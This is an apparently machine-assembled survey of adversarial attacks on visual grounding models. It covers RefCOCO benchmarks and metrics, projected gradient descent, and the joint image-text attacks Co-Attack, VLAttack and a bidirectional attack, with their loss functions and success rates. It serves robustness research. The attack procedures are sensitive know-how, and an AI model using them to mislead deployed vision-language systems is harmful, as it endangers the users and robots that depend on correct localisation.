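# Visual grounding under adversarial attack: loss of localisation accuracy and the testing of defences

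## The task, the benchmark splits and the measures of attack success

Visual grounding is the task of finding the region of an image that a piece of text describes. When the text singles out one object, researchers call the task referring expression comprehension and the text a referring expression. The model takes an image and an expression and returns a rectangular box, given as four numbers that fix its left, top, right and bottom edges. Robots that follow spoken instructions need this ability, as do programs that operate a computer by looking at its screen. An adversarial attack on a grounding model is a deliberate change to the input or the training data that leads the model to return a wrong box.

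Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a predicted box fits the correct one. It is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose a photograph 640 pixels wide and 480 high shows two men side by side, and a model is asked to locate "the man in the red cap". An annotator has drawn the correct box around the man on the left, from 100 to 300 pixels across and 80 to 380 down, an area of 60,000 pixels. One model returns a box slightly too low and too far right, from 130 to 310 across and 100 to 400 down (54,000 pixels). This box shares 170 × 280 = 47,600 pixels with the correct one, and together they cover 60,000 + 54,000 − 47,600 = 66,400, so its IoU is 0.72. Another model returns a box around the other man, from 260 to 440 across and 90 to 390 down (also 54,000 pixels). This box shares only 40 × 290 = 11,600 pixels with the correct one, and together they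 cover 102,400, so its IoU is 0.11.

Under the usual rule, a box passes if its IoU with the correct box is above 0.5. *Modeling Context in Referring Expressions* (Yu, Poirson and colleagues, 2016), the source of the standard test splits, used this rule, and nearly all later work has too. Acc@0.5 is the share of expressions for which the model's box passes. The misplaced box passes. The box around the other man fails, but so does a box around only the correct man's head and chest, from y = 80 to y = 220, which has an IoU of 0.47. A fall in Acc@0.5 under attack therefore does not show whether the model picked another object or drew a poor box around the correct one.

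Accuracy at stricter thresholds gives some idea of how loosely the accepted boxes fit. *Revisiting Referring Expression Comprehension Evaluation in the Era of Large Multimodal Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 models at several thresholds on a new benchmark, Ref-L4. MiniGPT-v2, a language model that also accepts images, reached 66.93% at 0.5, 50.50% at 0.75 and 25.30% at 0.9. About a quarter of the boxes accepted at 0.5 therefore had an IoU below 0.75, and a modest shift is enough to make such a box fail.

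### How a model produces a box

Early systems used an object detector to propose boxes and a second model to rank them against the expression. In the system of Yu and colleagues, a recurrent network estimates how probable the expression would be as a description of each box, given the box's visual features, its position and size, and its differences from other objects of the same category. The system then selects the box with the highest score. The detector limits the accuracy of any such system. With the annotators' own boxes as candidates, the best version scored 73.98% on images of people in RefCOCO and 76.59% on images of other objects. With boxes from a detector, it scored 67.64% and 55.16%, so imperfect detection lowered accuracy by about 6 percentage points on people and 21 on other objects.

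Later models compute the box coordinates directly. *FORUM* (2026) traces the change from detectors paired with a separate text encoder to end-to-end systems such as MDETR, GLIP and Grounding DINO. These systems combine image and text features in one network, which outputs the four coordinates as continuous numbers. Training reduces the distance between those numbers and the correct coordinates. Many of these models predict a set of boxes at once and keep the one that best matches the expression.

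Multimodal large language models (MLLMs) write the box as text. *Adversarial Robustness for Visual Grounding of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2024) reports that MiniGPT-v2 and Shikra express coordinates in natural language, while KOSMOS-2 adds special location tokens to its vocabulary. Current systems still use one of these two methods. *GroundAnything* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents a model with 1,000 coordinate tokens, and *ReferFlow* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) writes each coordinate as three decimal digits. If the unit is a thousandth of the image's width or height, the correct box in the photograph above is roughly 156, 167, 469, 792. An error in the first digit of a coordinate moves the edge much further than an error in the last. Writing 256 instead of 156, for example, moves the left edge by 64 pixels.

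An attacker targets a different quantity in each of these designs. With a ranking system, the attacker can try to raise the score of a wrong box above that of the right one, or make the detector miss the object. With a regression model, the attacker can increase the distance between the predicted box and the correct one. With an MLLM, the attacker can lower the probability of the correct coordinate digits or raise the probability of digits they choose.

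### RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg

Most published tests use three datasets, all built on photographs from Microsoft COCO, which labels 80 common object categories. RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ come from a two-player game. One player sees an image with an outlined object and types an expression that refers to it. The other sees the image and the expression and clicks on the object, and both score if the click is right. Every image contains at least two objects of the same category, so the category name alone is rarely enough to identify the object. Players could write anything for RefCOCO but could not use location words for RefCOCO+, so they had to describe appearance instead.

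One group of paid workers wrote the RefCOCOg expressions at their own pace, not in a game, and a second group checked them by clicking on the object described. These expressions are longer than those in RefCOCO and RefCOCO+. Yu and colleagues show a giraffe that is described as "giraffe on left" in RefCOCO, "giraffe with lowered head" in RefCOCO+, and "an adult giraffe scratching its back with its horn" in RefCOCOg.

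| Dataset | Images | Objects | Expressions | Words per expression | Expressions in the evaluation splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 19,994 | 50,000 | 142,209 | 3.61 | val 10,834; test A 5,657; test B 5,095 |
| RefCOCO+ | 19,992 | 49,856 | 141,564 | 3.53 | val 10,758; test A 5,726; test B 4,889 |
| RefCOCOg | 25,799 | 49,822 | 95,010 | 8.43 | val about 4,800; test about 9,600 |

The sizes of the RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ splits and the totals for RefCOCOg come from *Grounding Referring Expressions in Images by Variational Context* (2017), and the RefCOCOg split sizes come from *LaMER* (2026). Published counts for RefCOCOg differ. Yu and colleagues counted 85,474 expressions for 54,822 objects, while Qiao, Deng and Wu (2020), in the survey *Referring Expression Comprehension*, give 104,560 expressions for the same number of objects. The dataset has also had more than one partition.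 The original divided objects at random, so one object in a photograph could be used for training and another for testing. The newer one, which *Variational Context* (2019) describes, divides the dataset by image and adds a test set. Two papers that both report "RefCOCOg val" may therefore have scored different expressions.

Yu and colleagues noticed that about half of the objects in RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ are people, so they split the test images by object type. Test A consists of images with several people, and test B of images with several objects of other kinds. *Resilience through Scene Context in Visual Referring Expression Generation* (2024) reports about 1,900 objects in test A, all human, and 1,800 in test B, none human. Each object has about three expressions, so the results within a split are not independent of each other. If they were, an accuracy near 85% on the 5,095 expressions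 of RefCOCO test B would have a standard error of half a percentage point. The dependence makes the true uncertainty larger, so a difference of less than a point between two models deserves little weight.

Many recent papers combine the splits into one number, which can hide large differences between them. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), for instance, gives a single "RefCOCO-avg" of 89.1 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. *Qwen3-VL-Seg* (2026), which builds on the same model family, reports all eight splits. The plain mean of its eight scores is 89.7, but they range from 94.6 on RefCOCO test A to 82.2 on RefCOCO+ test B. Within RefCOCO+, the scores for people and for other objects differ by almost ten points.

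The ranking of models can depend on the split as well. *Ref-YOLO-World* (2026), a small detector for devices with little computing power, comes within 0.04 points of the EEVG model on RefCOCO val, beats it on both RefCOCOg splits, and trails it on RefCOCO test B and on RefCOCO+ val and test B. Attacks can also affect the splits unevenly. If an attack makes localisation fail for objects but largely not for people, the average will fall moderately, which misrepresents the effect on both groups.

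### Label errors and current clean scores

Errors in the annotated boxes and expressions make benchmark scores less reliable. To build Ref-L4, Chen and colleagues manually checked the validation and test sets of the three datasets. They found 3,054 faulty annotations among 21,586 in RefCOCO (14%), 5,201 among 21,373 in RefCOCO+ (24%) and 675 among 14,498 in RefCOCOg (5%). The faults included misspelt expressions, expressions that do not fit the object, and badly drawn boxes.

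A model can legitimately score above 86% on RefCOCO with the faulty items included. When Chen and colleagues removed those items and rescored four models, including OFA-L both with and without fine-tuning on the dataset, accuracy rose by 1.57 to 3.08 points. The most accurate model, CogVLM-Grounding, went from 92.44% to 94.58% on RefCOCO and from 88.55% to 91.43% on RefCOCO+. Its RefCOCO scores imply that it answered about 2,430 of the 3,054 faulty items correctly, or four in five. Many of the faults are evidently mild, such as a typing error that leaves the meaning clear.

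Annotation errors matter more when a model's accuracy is close to 100%. By the same calculation, CogVLM-Grounding missed about 1,630 expressions on the original RefCOCO splits, and nearly two in five of those misses fall on faulty annotations. Dataset errors therefore account for part of the gap between a strong model's score and 100%. When two models differ by a point or two in clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered inputs), the cause may be how each handles bad labels. Bad labels cannot explain a fall of fifty points under attack, because the same labels are used to score the model before and after.

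The next table compares MiniGPT-v2, the 2023 model that Gao, Bai and colleagues attacked, with later models. The RefCOCO-family figures for MiniGPT-v2 are unweighted means over the splits they report, and those for CogVLM-Grounding are Chen and colleagues' scores on the combined validation and test data. The remaining rows come from *ReferFlow*, which gives one figure per dataset.

| Model | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg | Ref-L4 |
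|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-v2 (7B, 2023) | 85.5 | 76.4 | 81.8 | 66.9 |
| CogVLM-Grounding (2023) | 92.4 | 88.6 | 90.7 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3-VL (2B, 2025) | 87.4 | 78.1 | 84.9 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3.5 (27B, 2026) | 92.5 | 89.6 | 90.6 | 90.2 |
| ReferFlow (2B, 2026) | 94.6 | 90.6 | 92.9 | 94.3 |

Three years of progress from MiniGPT-v2 to ReferFlow raised scores by nine points on RefCOCO and by 27 points on Ref-L4, where expressions average 24.2 words and the objects belong to 365 categories. *Ref-Adv* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes current models as near the ceiling on the older datasets, often scoring above 90%. On the paper's own expressions, which are paired with hard distractors, even ReferFlow scores only 67.7%.

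Scores on other scales do not belong in the table. *GroundAnything* reports a score of 77.81 on the RefCOCO family for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, but it uses a measure called F1mIoU. Qwen3-VL's 4B model scores 75.24 on that measure, while Qwen's own report gives 89.0 for a model of the same size.

Most of the models in the attack literature are about as old as MiniGPT-v2 or older. Their measured losses do not necessarily apply to a 2026 model, which has different weights and far more training data. The newer models' scores on unaltered images do not measure their resistance to attack. These MLLMs still use a vision encoder to turn the image into features and still write coordinates as tokens, and both steps are open to the attacks used on their predecessors.

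### What the attacker may change and what he knows

A statement about an attack needs a threat model, which fixes what the attacker can alter, what he knows about the victim and what he wants. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in their *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models*, put the general case as follows. A model $M$ receives an image $x$ and a text $t$. The attacker looks for altered inputs $x^{adv}$ and $t^{adv}$ such that

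$$M(x^{adv}, t^{adv}) \neq M(x, t), \quad \|x^{adv} - x\|_p \le \epsilon, \quad \|t^{adv} - t\|_p \le \epsilon.$$

An adversarial attack must change the model's output while keeping the inputs close to the originals. In grounding, a box that shifts by one pixel is already a different output, so papers use a stricter criterion. An untargeted attack succeeds when the predicted box's IoU with the correct box falls to 0.5 or below, and a targeted attack succeeds when its IoU with a particular wrong box rises above 0.5. The requirement that inputs stay close also needs interpretation for text. Distance between two images has a plain numerical meaning, but distance between two sentences depends on whether one counts letters, words or changes of meaning.

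Most work on images measures a perturbation by its largest change to any single pixel value, known as the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The perturbation budget ε is the limit on that change. Gao, Bai and colleagues set it at 16 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, or 16/255, so a pixel whose red value is 120 may end up anywhere between 104 and 136. Each change is small, but a colour photograph of 640 by 480 has 921,600 such values, and the attacker chooses the change to each separately. The budget alone does not determine whether people notice the result. Much research on image classifiers uses 4/255 or 8/255, so 16/255 is relatively large.

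An attacker may also change only the expression, or change both the image and the expression. An attacker with access to the training data can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays inactive until a hidden trigger appears in the input. A pixel budget does not cover this case in the same way, because the damage is done during training, before the model receives the input.

The attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much as their reach. In a white-box attack, which Gao, Bai and colleagues assume, the attacker has the victim's architecture and weights and can compute how every pixel influences the output. This assumption is realistic for models whose weights anyone can download. Companies that sell access to a model usually withhold the weights, so the attacker must either send queries and observe the answers or prepare the image on a substitute model and hope that it also fools the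 victim. Using a substitute is called a transfer attack, and Jiang and colleagues name CLIP and BLIP, two widely available image-and-text models, as common substitutes. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the victim's defence and plans around it. A model that loses little accuracy under a transfer attack may still lose much more under a white-box attack, and a defence that stops an attacker who is unaware of it may not stop one who knows about it.

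### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Gao, Bai and colleagues take from Madry and colleagues' work of 2018 on image classifiers. It alters the image in many small steps. For an untargeted attack each step is

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x_k + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(x_k, t, b))\big).$$

Here $x_k$ is the image after $k$ steps, $t$ the expression and $b$ the correct box. The loss $L$ grows as the model's answer moves away from $b$. Its gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for every pixel value, whether a slight increase would make the answer worse or better. The sign function keeps only the direction of that effect, so each value moves up or down by the step size $\alpha$, or stays where it is if its gradient is zero. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then takes any value that is more than ε from the original image,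 or outside the range from 0 to 255, and brings it back within those limits. A targeted attack replaces $b$ with the wrong box that the attacker wants and subtracts the step, so that the model's answer moves towards that box.

With Gao, Bai and colleagues' settings (100 steps, $\alpha$ = 1, ε = 16), the red value of 120 would rise by 1 at each step as long as the gradient stayed positive, reaching 136 after sixteen steps. The seventeenth step would take it to 137, and the projection would return it to 136. If changes to other pixels later reversed the gradient's sign, the value would start to fall. The attack uses the remaining steps to find a better combination of changes within the same budget. A variant, APGD, shortens its step when progress stalls, so the attacker does not have to choose $\alpha$.

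PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst image within the budget, so the accuracy measured under PGD is an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest attack within that budget. A model that keeps 60% accuracy under PGD may be robust, or the attack may have had too few steps, a poorly chosen loss, or a gradient that part of the defence had made uninformative.

### Measures of success

Let $A$ be clean accuracy and $A'$ accuracy on the same split under attack. The simplest measure is the loss in percentage points,

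$$D = A - A'.$$

One of Gao, Bai and colleagues' untargeted attacks reduced MiniGPT-v2's accuracy on RefCOCO+ from 82.57% to 27.78% on test A, where the targets are people, and from 70.30% to 12.64% on test B, where they are other objects. The losses are similar in percentage points, at 54.79 and 57.66.

The loss relative to clean accuracy is

$$R = \frac{A - A'}{A}.$$

For the same results, the relative loss is 66% on test A and 82% on test B. By this measure the splits differ widely, since the attack left about a third of the original accuracy on people and less than a fifth on other objects. Neither measure is right in general. The loss in points favours weak models, which have less accuracy to lose, while the relative loss can make a small drop in a weak model look large, as when accuracy falls from 10% to 5%. A reader can calculate either measure from the accuracies before and after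 the attack.

A targeted attack needs a different count. Let $H'$ be the share of expressions for which the attacked model returns the target box, with an IoU above 0.5, and $H$ the share for which it returns that same box on the unaltered image. The attack's own contribution is

$$G = H' - H.$$

$H$ is seldom zero, because models make mistakes without being attacked and a target box may overlap the correct one so heavily that one answer matches both. Gao, Bai and colleagues tried to make MiniGPT-v2 answer each expression with the box of another object in the same image. On RefCOCO+, the attacked model hit the target boxes in 30.66% of cases on test A and 33.22% on test B, but without any attack it already hit them in 7.87% and 14.1% of cases. The net gain was therefore larger on test A (22.79 points) than on test B (19.12 points), although the raw success rate was higher on test B.

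Many papers report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that reach their goal. The term has no single definition, and the choice of denominator can change the figure by several percentage points. For example, suppose a model gets 850 of 1,000 expressions right before an attack and 300 right after it, made up of 290 of the original 850 and 10 that it had previously missed. If every wrong box after the attack counts as a success, the ASR is 700 out of 1,000, or 70%. If the ASR covers only the 850 expressions that the model originally got right, it is 560 out of 850, or 65.9%. The relative loss $R$ is 64.7%, because it subtracts the 10 newly correct answers from the 560 lost ones.

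The versions of the attack success rate (ASR) differ most for weak attacks. An attack that changed nothing would still score 15% if all wrong boxes were counted, but zero if only reversals were counted. For a targeted attack, the ASR is usually $H'$, which has the same baseline problem unless the paper also gives $H$. When a model has to click on a button instead of drawing a box, success depends on where the click lands.

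### Attack and natural corruption

Images can also be degraded without an adversary. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) built *R2-Bench* to measure how ordinary disturbances affect models that locate objects from a description. They sort 32 types of disturbance by origin: the source of the description (spelling and grammar mistakes), the environment (snow, fog, frost), the sensor (blur, noise, poor contrast and, in text, missing characters) and transmission (compression). Each type has low, medium and high severity levels, and the general test combines at most two types at a time.

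On the RefCOCO family, *R2-Bench* tests models that outline the object's exact shape. It scores them by the mean IoU between predicted and correct shapes, so its figures are not comparable with Acc@0.5. On RefCOCO, PolyFormer, the most robust of the five models, fell from 0.76 on clean data to 0.70, 0.64 and 0.57 as severity rose. LAVT, another of the five, fell from 0.74 to 0.58 at low severity. Across all the benchmark's tasks, frost was the most damaging visual disturbance, perhaps because it covers and distorts the whole image. Changes in brightness and colour saturation had little effect.

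Such a corruption differs from an attack because it does not depend on the model being tested. PGD uses the victim's gradients at every step to choose changes that worsen that model's output on that expression. The corruption can still be the larger change, since heavy frost alters many pixels by far more than 16/255. A corruption benchmark estimates average performance under conditions that might occur in use, while an attack estimates how bad the result can be within a budget, so a good score in fog is no evidence of resistance to PGD. Random noise within the same ε is a useful control. If accuracy stays almost intact under the noise but not under the attack, the loss comes from the search and not from the mere presence of noise.

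## Attacks that alter the image and the text together

A grounding model matches an image against an expression, so an attacker who can change both can disrupt the match in two ways. In the photograph of the two men, altered pixels can weaken the visual evidence for a red cap, and an altered word can slightly change the description the model has to match. Each change alone may be too small to make the predicted box wrong, but together they may push its IoU below 0.5.

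*Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Zhang, Yi and Sang, 2022) compared changes to the text, to the image and to both. Its grounding model was ALBEF, a 2021 model that encodes the image and the text separately and then combines them in a fusion encoder, where text tokens attend to image regions. Like the early grounding systems, ALBEF ranks boxes from a detector. It ranks them using a heat map of the image regions that most influenced the match with the expression, so an attack has to move the heat towards a wrong box. The attacker could change each pixel value by at most 2/255, an eighth of the limit that Gao, Bai and colleagues set for attacks on MiniGPT-v2, and could replace one token of the expression.

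The table gives the attack success rates on RefCOCO+, in per cent, when the attacker computes the two changes without coordinating them.

| Split | Text only | Image only | Both, uncoordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| val | 9.82 | 15.97 | 19.21 |
| test A (people) | 10.79 | 16.59 | 22.33 |
| test B (other objects) | 6.81 | 11.94 | 13.99 |

Changing both inputs did the most harm on every split, but adding the text attack raised the image attack's success rate by only 2 to 6 points. The increase would have been larger if the two attacks worked independently. On val, the image attack fails on 84.03% of the expressions, and if the text attack succeeded on 9.82% of those, the combined rate would be 24.2% instead of the measured 19.2%. The same calculation gives 25.6% for test A and 17.9% for test B, both above the measured rates. The same fragile expressions may fail under either attack, or the two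 changes may partly undo each other. The paper gives neither a formula for the success rate in grounding nor ALBEF's clean accuracy, so these figures cannot be converted into Acc@0.5.

### How two changes cancel

An encoder turns its input into a long list of numbers, the embedding, which one can picture as a point in space. A change to the image moves that point some distance in some direction, and so does a change to the text. If the two moves have lengths $a$ and $b$ and the angle between them is $\beta$, the combined move has length

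$$\sqrt{a^2 + b^2 + 2ab\cos\beta}.$$

Suppose the image change moves the embedding by 4 units and the word change moves it by 3. The combined shift is 7 units if both moves are in the same direction, 5 if they are at right angles, and 1 if they are in opposite directions. When the angle between them exceeds about 112 degrees, the combined shift is smaller than the image change alone would produce, so the attacker would do better to leave the text unchanged. At 120 degrees, for example, it is 3.6 units. A real network does not add the two moves this simply, but the example shows why two changes that are effective separately can be weak together.

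Changing the image and text without coordination can succeed less often than changing the image alone, which Zhang and colleagues call a "1+1<1" effect. They tested this on SNLI-VE, a dataset for visual entailment, in which a model decides whether an image supports a sentence. The angles between the uncoordinated image and text changes ranged from 0 to 180 degrees. Against ALBEF, PGD on the image alone succeeded in 77.30% of cases, and the uncoordinated pair in 70.57%. Against TCL, a model of similar design, the rate fell from 72.47% to 66.46%.

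Whether the image and text changes cancel each other out depends on what the attacker optimises. The attacks in those tests targeted the model's final answer. When the attacks were instead optimised to move the fusion encoder's embedding as far as possible, the uncoordinated pair outperformed the image change alone on ALBEF, 52.72% to 42.28%.

### Co-Attack

Zhang and colleagues designed Co-Attack so that the changes to the image and the text reinforce each other. It changes the text first because words are discrete. An attacker can change a pixel value slightly but must replace a whole word. The BERT-Attack method uses the language model BERT to propose up to ten substitutes for a word, and Co-Attack picks the one that moves the fused embedding furthest before changing the image.

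The altered text then stays fixed while Co-Attack changes the image in ten PGD steps. Let $x$ and $t$ be the original image and text, $x'$ and $t'$ the altered ones, and $E$ the output of the fusion encoder. The image steps maximise

$$\mathcal{L}\big(E(x', t'),\, E(x, t')\big) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}\big(E(x', t'),\, E(x, t)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The first term rewards the image change for moving the embedding away from where the word change left it. On its own, this term would accept a move in any direction, including back towards the starting point. The second term rewards distance from the embedding of the original pair, so a move that undoes the word change scores badly. Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 3. In their trials on entailment, leaving out the second term weakened the attack, while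 any weight from 1 to 5 gave similar results.

Coordinating the two attacks brought most of the angles below 90 degrees and raised the success rate on entailment to 79.27% for ALBEF and 76.43% for TCL. These rates are 9 to 10 points higher than those of the uncoordinated pair but only 2 to 4 points higher than those of the image attack alone, so most of the improvement comes from reversing the drop caused by the badly chosen word.

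CLIP has no fusion encoder and embeds the image and the text separately. Against CLIP, Co-Attack pushes the image embedding away from both its original position and the embedding of the altered text. When CLIP was used to retrieve captions for images in the Flickr30K dataset, coordinating the image and text attacks raised the success rate from 64.00% to 73.80%. On the same task with ALBEF and the MSCOCO dataset, however, the uncoordinated attacks did slightly better, at 60.54% against 58.84%.

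Zhang and colleagues illustrate Co-Attack's effect on grounding with heat maps for one example from RefCOCO+, but they give no success rate. Changing only the image or only the text barely moves the highlighted region, changing both without coordination shifts it slightly, and Co-Attack moves it off the object.

### VLAttack

Co-Attack requires the weights of the model under attack. Many developers take a public pre-trained model, train it further on their own data (fine-tuning), and keep the resulting weights private. *VLATTACK* (Yin, Ye and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) examines how much damage an attacker can do with only the public version's weights. The attacker knows which model the developer started from and can send inputs to the fine-tuned version and see its answers, but cannot read its weights, all of which fine-tuning has changed.

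VLAttack tries the image first. It runs PGD on the public model, with a loss that compares the internal features of the original and the altered image:

$$L = \sum_{i,j} \cos\big(F_{i,j}(x), F_{i,j}(x')\big) + \sum_{k,m} \cos\big(G_{k,m}(x,t), G_{k,m}(x',t)\big).$$

Here $F_{i,j}$ is the feature vector at position $j$ in block $i$ of the image encoder, and $G_{k,m}$ is the vector for image token $m$ in block $k$ of the part that processes image and text together. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, so the attack lowers $L$ to make the features differ in every block. The loss does not use a box or an answer, so the same procedure works against models fine-tuned for grounding, question answering or captioning. Yin and colleagues call this step the block-wise similarity attack (BSA). After 20 steps, VLAttack sends the altered image with the original expression to the fine-tuned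 model and stops if the box is wrong.

If the predicted box is still correct, VLAttack returns to the original image and changes the text instead. It uses BERT-Attack to generate candidate texts by replacing one word at a time, and keeps only those that a separate sentence encoder scores above 0.95 for similarity to the original text. It then gives each remaining candidate to the fine-tuned model with the unaltered image.

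If no candidate works, VLAttack alternates between the two inputs. It ranks the candidates by similarity to the original and divides the remaining 20 image steps equally among them, so four candidates would get five steps each. It pairs the first candidate with the image from the first stage and queries the model. If the model still predicts the correct box, VLAttack alters the image for five more steps, using the new wording in the loss, and queries again. If that also fails, it repeats the process with the next candidate, starting from the latest image. With twenty candidates, the procedure can take about 60 queries for one expression.

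Yin and colleagues tested UniTAB and OFA, two models that output box coordinates as part of a token sequence. They drew 5,000 expressions from each validation set, all of which the model located correctly before the attack. The pixel budget was 4/255, and the attacker could change one word. The attack success rate is the share of the 5,000 expressions that the model gets wrong after the attack. Yin and colleagues did not use test A or test B, so the results cannot show whether the attack affects the localisation of people and other objects differently.

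| Model | Validation set | Text only (BERT-Attack) | Image only (BSA) | Co-Attack | VLAttack | VLAttack minus image only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniTAB | RefCOCO | 13.68 | 89.70 | 56.48 | 93.52 | 3.82 |
| UniTAB | RefCOCO+ | 6.40 | 90.96 | 68.69 | 93.40 | 2.44 |
| UniTAB | RefCOCOg | 22.03 | 91.31 | 65.50 | 95.61 | 4.30 |
| OFA | RefCOCO | 13.15 | 40.82 | 32.04 | 56.62 | 15.80 |
| OFA | RefCOCO+ | 4.66 | 46.44 | 45.28 | 58.14 | 11.70 |
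| OFA | RefCOCOg | 19.23 | 54.63 | 30.53 | 73.30 | 18.67 |

Of the answers that survived the image attack, changing the text as well broke 27% to 49% on UniTAB and 22% to 41% on OFA. For both models, the share was lowest on RefCOCO+ and highest on RefCOCOg, whose longer expressions offer more words to replace. Replacing one word in a long sentence is also more likely to pass the similarity test. Measured across all answers, the text seems to matter far more for OFA, but the image attack had already broken about nine in ten of UniTAB's answers and left few for the text to break.

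On OFA, some of the gain must come from changes that worked only in combination. The image-only and text-only success rates on RefCOCO add up to 53.97%, so the separate attacks could together have broken at most that share of the expressions, yet VLAttack broke 56.62%. On RefCOCO+ the sum is 51.10% and VLAttack reached 58.14%. Repeated attempts explain part of the advantage, since an expression counts as broken if any of dozens of image-text pairs breaks it. Yin and colleagues tested this on UniTAB with a simpler version that paired each candidate text with the image from the first stage, without altering the image further. It beat the two separate attacks but did less well than the full search.

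The quality of the image step mattered more than whether the attack also changed the text. BSA, which changes only pixels, beat Co-Attack, which changes both inputs, in all six comparisons. Co-Attack was at a disadvantage, though, because its design assumes access to the victim's own weights. When Yin and colleagues replaced plain PGD with a variant that uses momentum, the success rate of the image-only attack on UniTAB and RefCOCOg fell from 91.31% to 87.39%. The full attack's rate fell only from 95.61% to 94.34%, because the text search made up for most of the loss in the image step.

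UniTAB kept fewer than one in ten of its correct answers, but in the grounding examples that Yin and colleagues describe, the attack stretches and deforms the original box. They chose a budget of 4/255 for grounding, compared with 16/255 for their other tasks, because changing a single coordinate can strongly affect the result.

### One altered image for many descriptions

Both attacks tailor the altered image to one sentence. If a user writes "the guy on the left" instead of "the man in the red cap", the model may still draw the right box on the same altered photograph. In *MBA* (later retitled "Proxy-Embedding as an Adversarial Teacher"), Chen, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem for referring segmentation, in which the model marks the pixels of the described object instead of drawing a box. Their Multimodal Bidirectional Attack looks for one altered image on which the model marks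 nothing, whatever description the user gives.

The simplest method is to run PGD against a single description, but the resulting image often fails to mislead the model when the wording changes. A better one adds up the losses for several descriptions, so that each step has to work for all of them. The bidirectional attack also shifts the descriptions while it works on the image. It does not replace words. It adds a small perturbation $p_k$ to the embedding $e_k$ of each description $k$, and solves

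$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \;\; \max_{\|p_k\|_\infty \le 0.2} \;\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} L\big(x + \delta,\; e_k + p_k\big),$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the image and $L$ measures how far the model's output is from an empty mask. The image steps reduce $L$. After every ten of them, the attack takes a step on the embeddings in the opposite direction, towards a version of the description for which the model marks the object again. The next image steps must then overcome this harder version. Once the image is ready, the attacker discards the perturbed embeddings, and the user's own text reaches the model unaltered. The attack thus uses both inputs in preparation but changes only the image in the end.

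Chen, Fu and colleagues took 750 images from each of the three RefCOCO datasets. For each object in an image, they used one expression to prepare the attack and kept the others for testing. They report roughly four test expressions for every one used in preparation, which is hard to reconcile with RefCOCO's average of 2.8 expressions per object. All attacks had white-box access and a budget of 16/255. An attack counts as successful if the model returns a mask with fewer than 30% as many pixels as the correct mask. Because this criterion measures only size, it counts a small mask in the right place as a successful attack and a large mask on the wrong object as a failed one.

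The next table gives the success rates, in per cent, on expressions that played no part in preparing the image.

| Model | Dataset | One description | Several descriptions | Bidirectional attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVF-SAM | RefCOCO | 36.61 | 81.72 | 84.06 |
| EVF-SAM | RefCOCO+ | 18.43 | 75.26 | 77.12 |
| EVF-SAM | RefCOCOg | 19.07 | 77.00 | 79.12 |
| EVF-SAM2 | RefCOCO | 15.97 | 26.39 | 34.55 |
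| EVF-SAM2 | RefCOCO+ | 10.25 | 25.01 | 32.54 |
| EVF-SAM2 | RefCOCOg | 12.00 | 23.97 | 32.65 |
| DMMI | RefCOCO | 43.07 | 65.97 | 71.02 |
| DMMI | RefCOCO+ | 35.03 | 64.01 | 70.14 |
| DMMI | RefCOCOg | 27.00 | 57.07 | 63.46 |

Most of the improvement comes from using several descriptions. On EVF-SAM this added 45 to 58 points, and perturbing the embeddings added about 2 more. The perturbed embeddings added 5 to 6 points on DMMI and around 8 on EVF-SAM2. Part of the large gain on EVF-SAM from using several descriptions arises because they refer to different objects in the image, not because their wording varies. An attack prepared with one sentence about the man on the left is not optimised to hide the man on the right, but the test includes sentences about both.

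How much the perturbed embeddings help also depends on tuning, which an attacker would have to repeat for each new model. On EVF-SAM and RefCOCO, perturbing only the output of the text encoder gave 80.58%, slightly less than the 81.72% from several unperturbed descriptions. Perturbing a later point in the network gave the higher figure of 84.06%. A different point worked best for EVF-SAM2, and the main table reports the better choice for each model. Perturbing the embeddings after every image step instead of every tenth reduced the rate on EVF-SAM to 78.57%.

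EVF-SAM2 resisted attack much better than EVF-SAM. Chen, Fu and colleagues attribute this to its memory mechanism, which draws on earlier images and prompts, but they used single photographs and did not test the model with the mechanism switched off. DMMI is a special case for another reason: Hu, Wang and colleagues designed it to handle expressions that match no object or several objects, so an empty mask is a normal answer.

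The success rate also rises sharply with the budget. In a series whose figure at 16/255 matches the one for DMMI on RefCOCOg, the bidirectional attack succeeded 10.83% of the time at 4/255, 30.57% at 8/255 and 48.41% at 12/255. Its lead over the simpler method with several descriptions was 1.7 points at the smallest budget and 6.4 at the largest. Even when the attacker had full access to the weights, images that defeat many descriptions were rare at 4/255, the budget Yin and colleagues used.

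### Who controls the words

In most uses of grounding, the attacker does not write the expression. For example, the owner of a household robot decides what to ask for, and a stranger can at most influence what the camera sees. A joint attack suits cases where one party supplies both inputs, such as when a seller uploads a product photograph and its caption to a service that locates the item. Software between the user and the model could also alter both inputs, but it could simply replace the box that the model returns.

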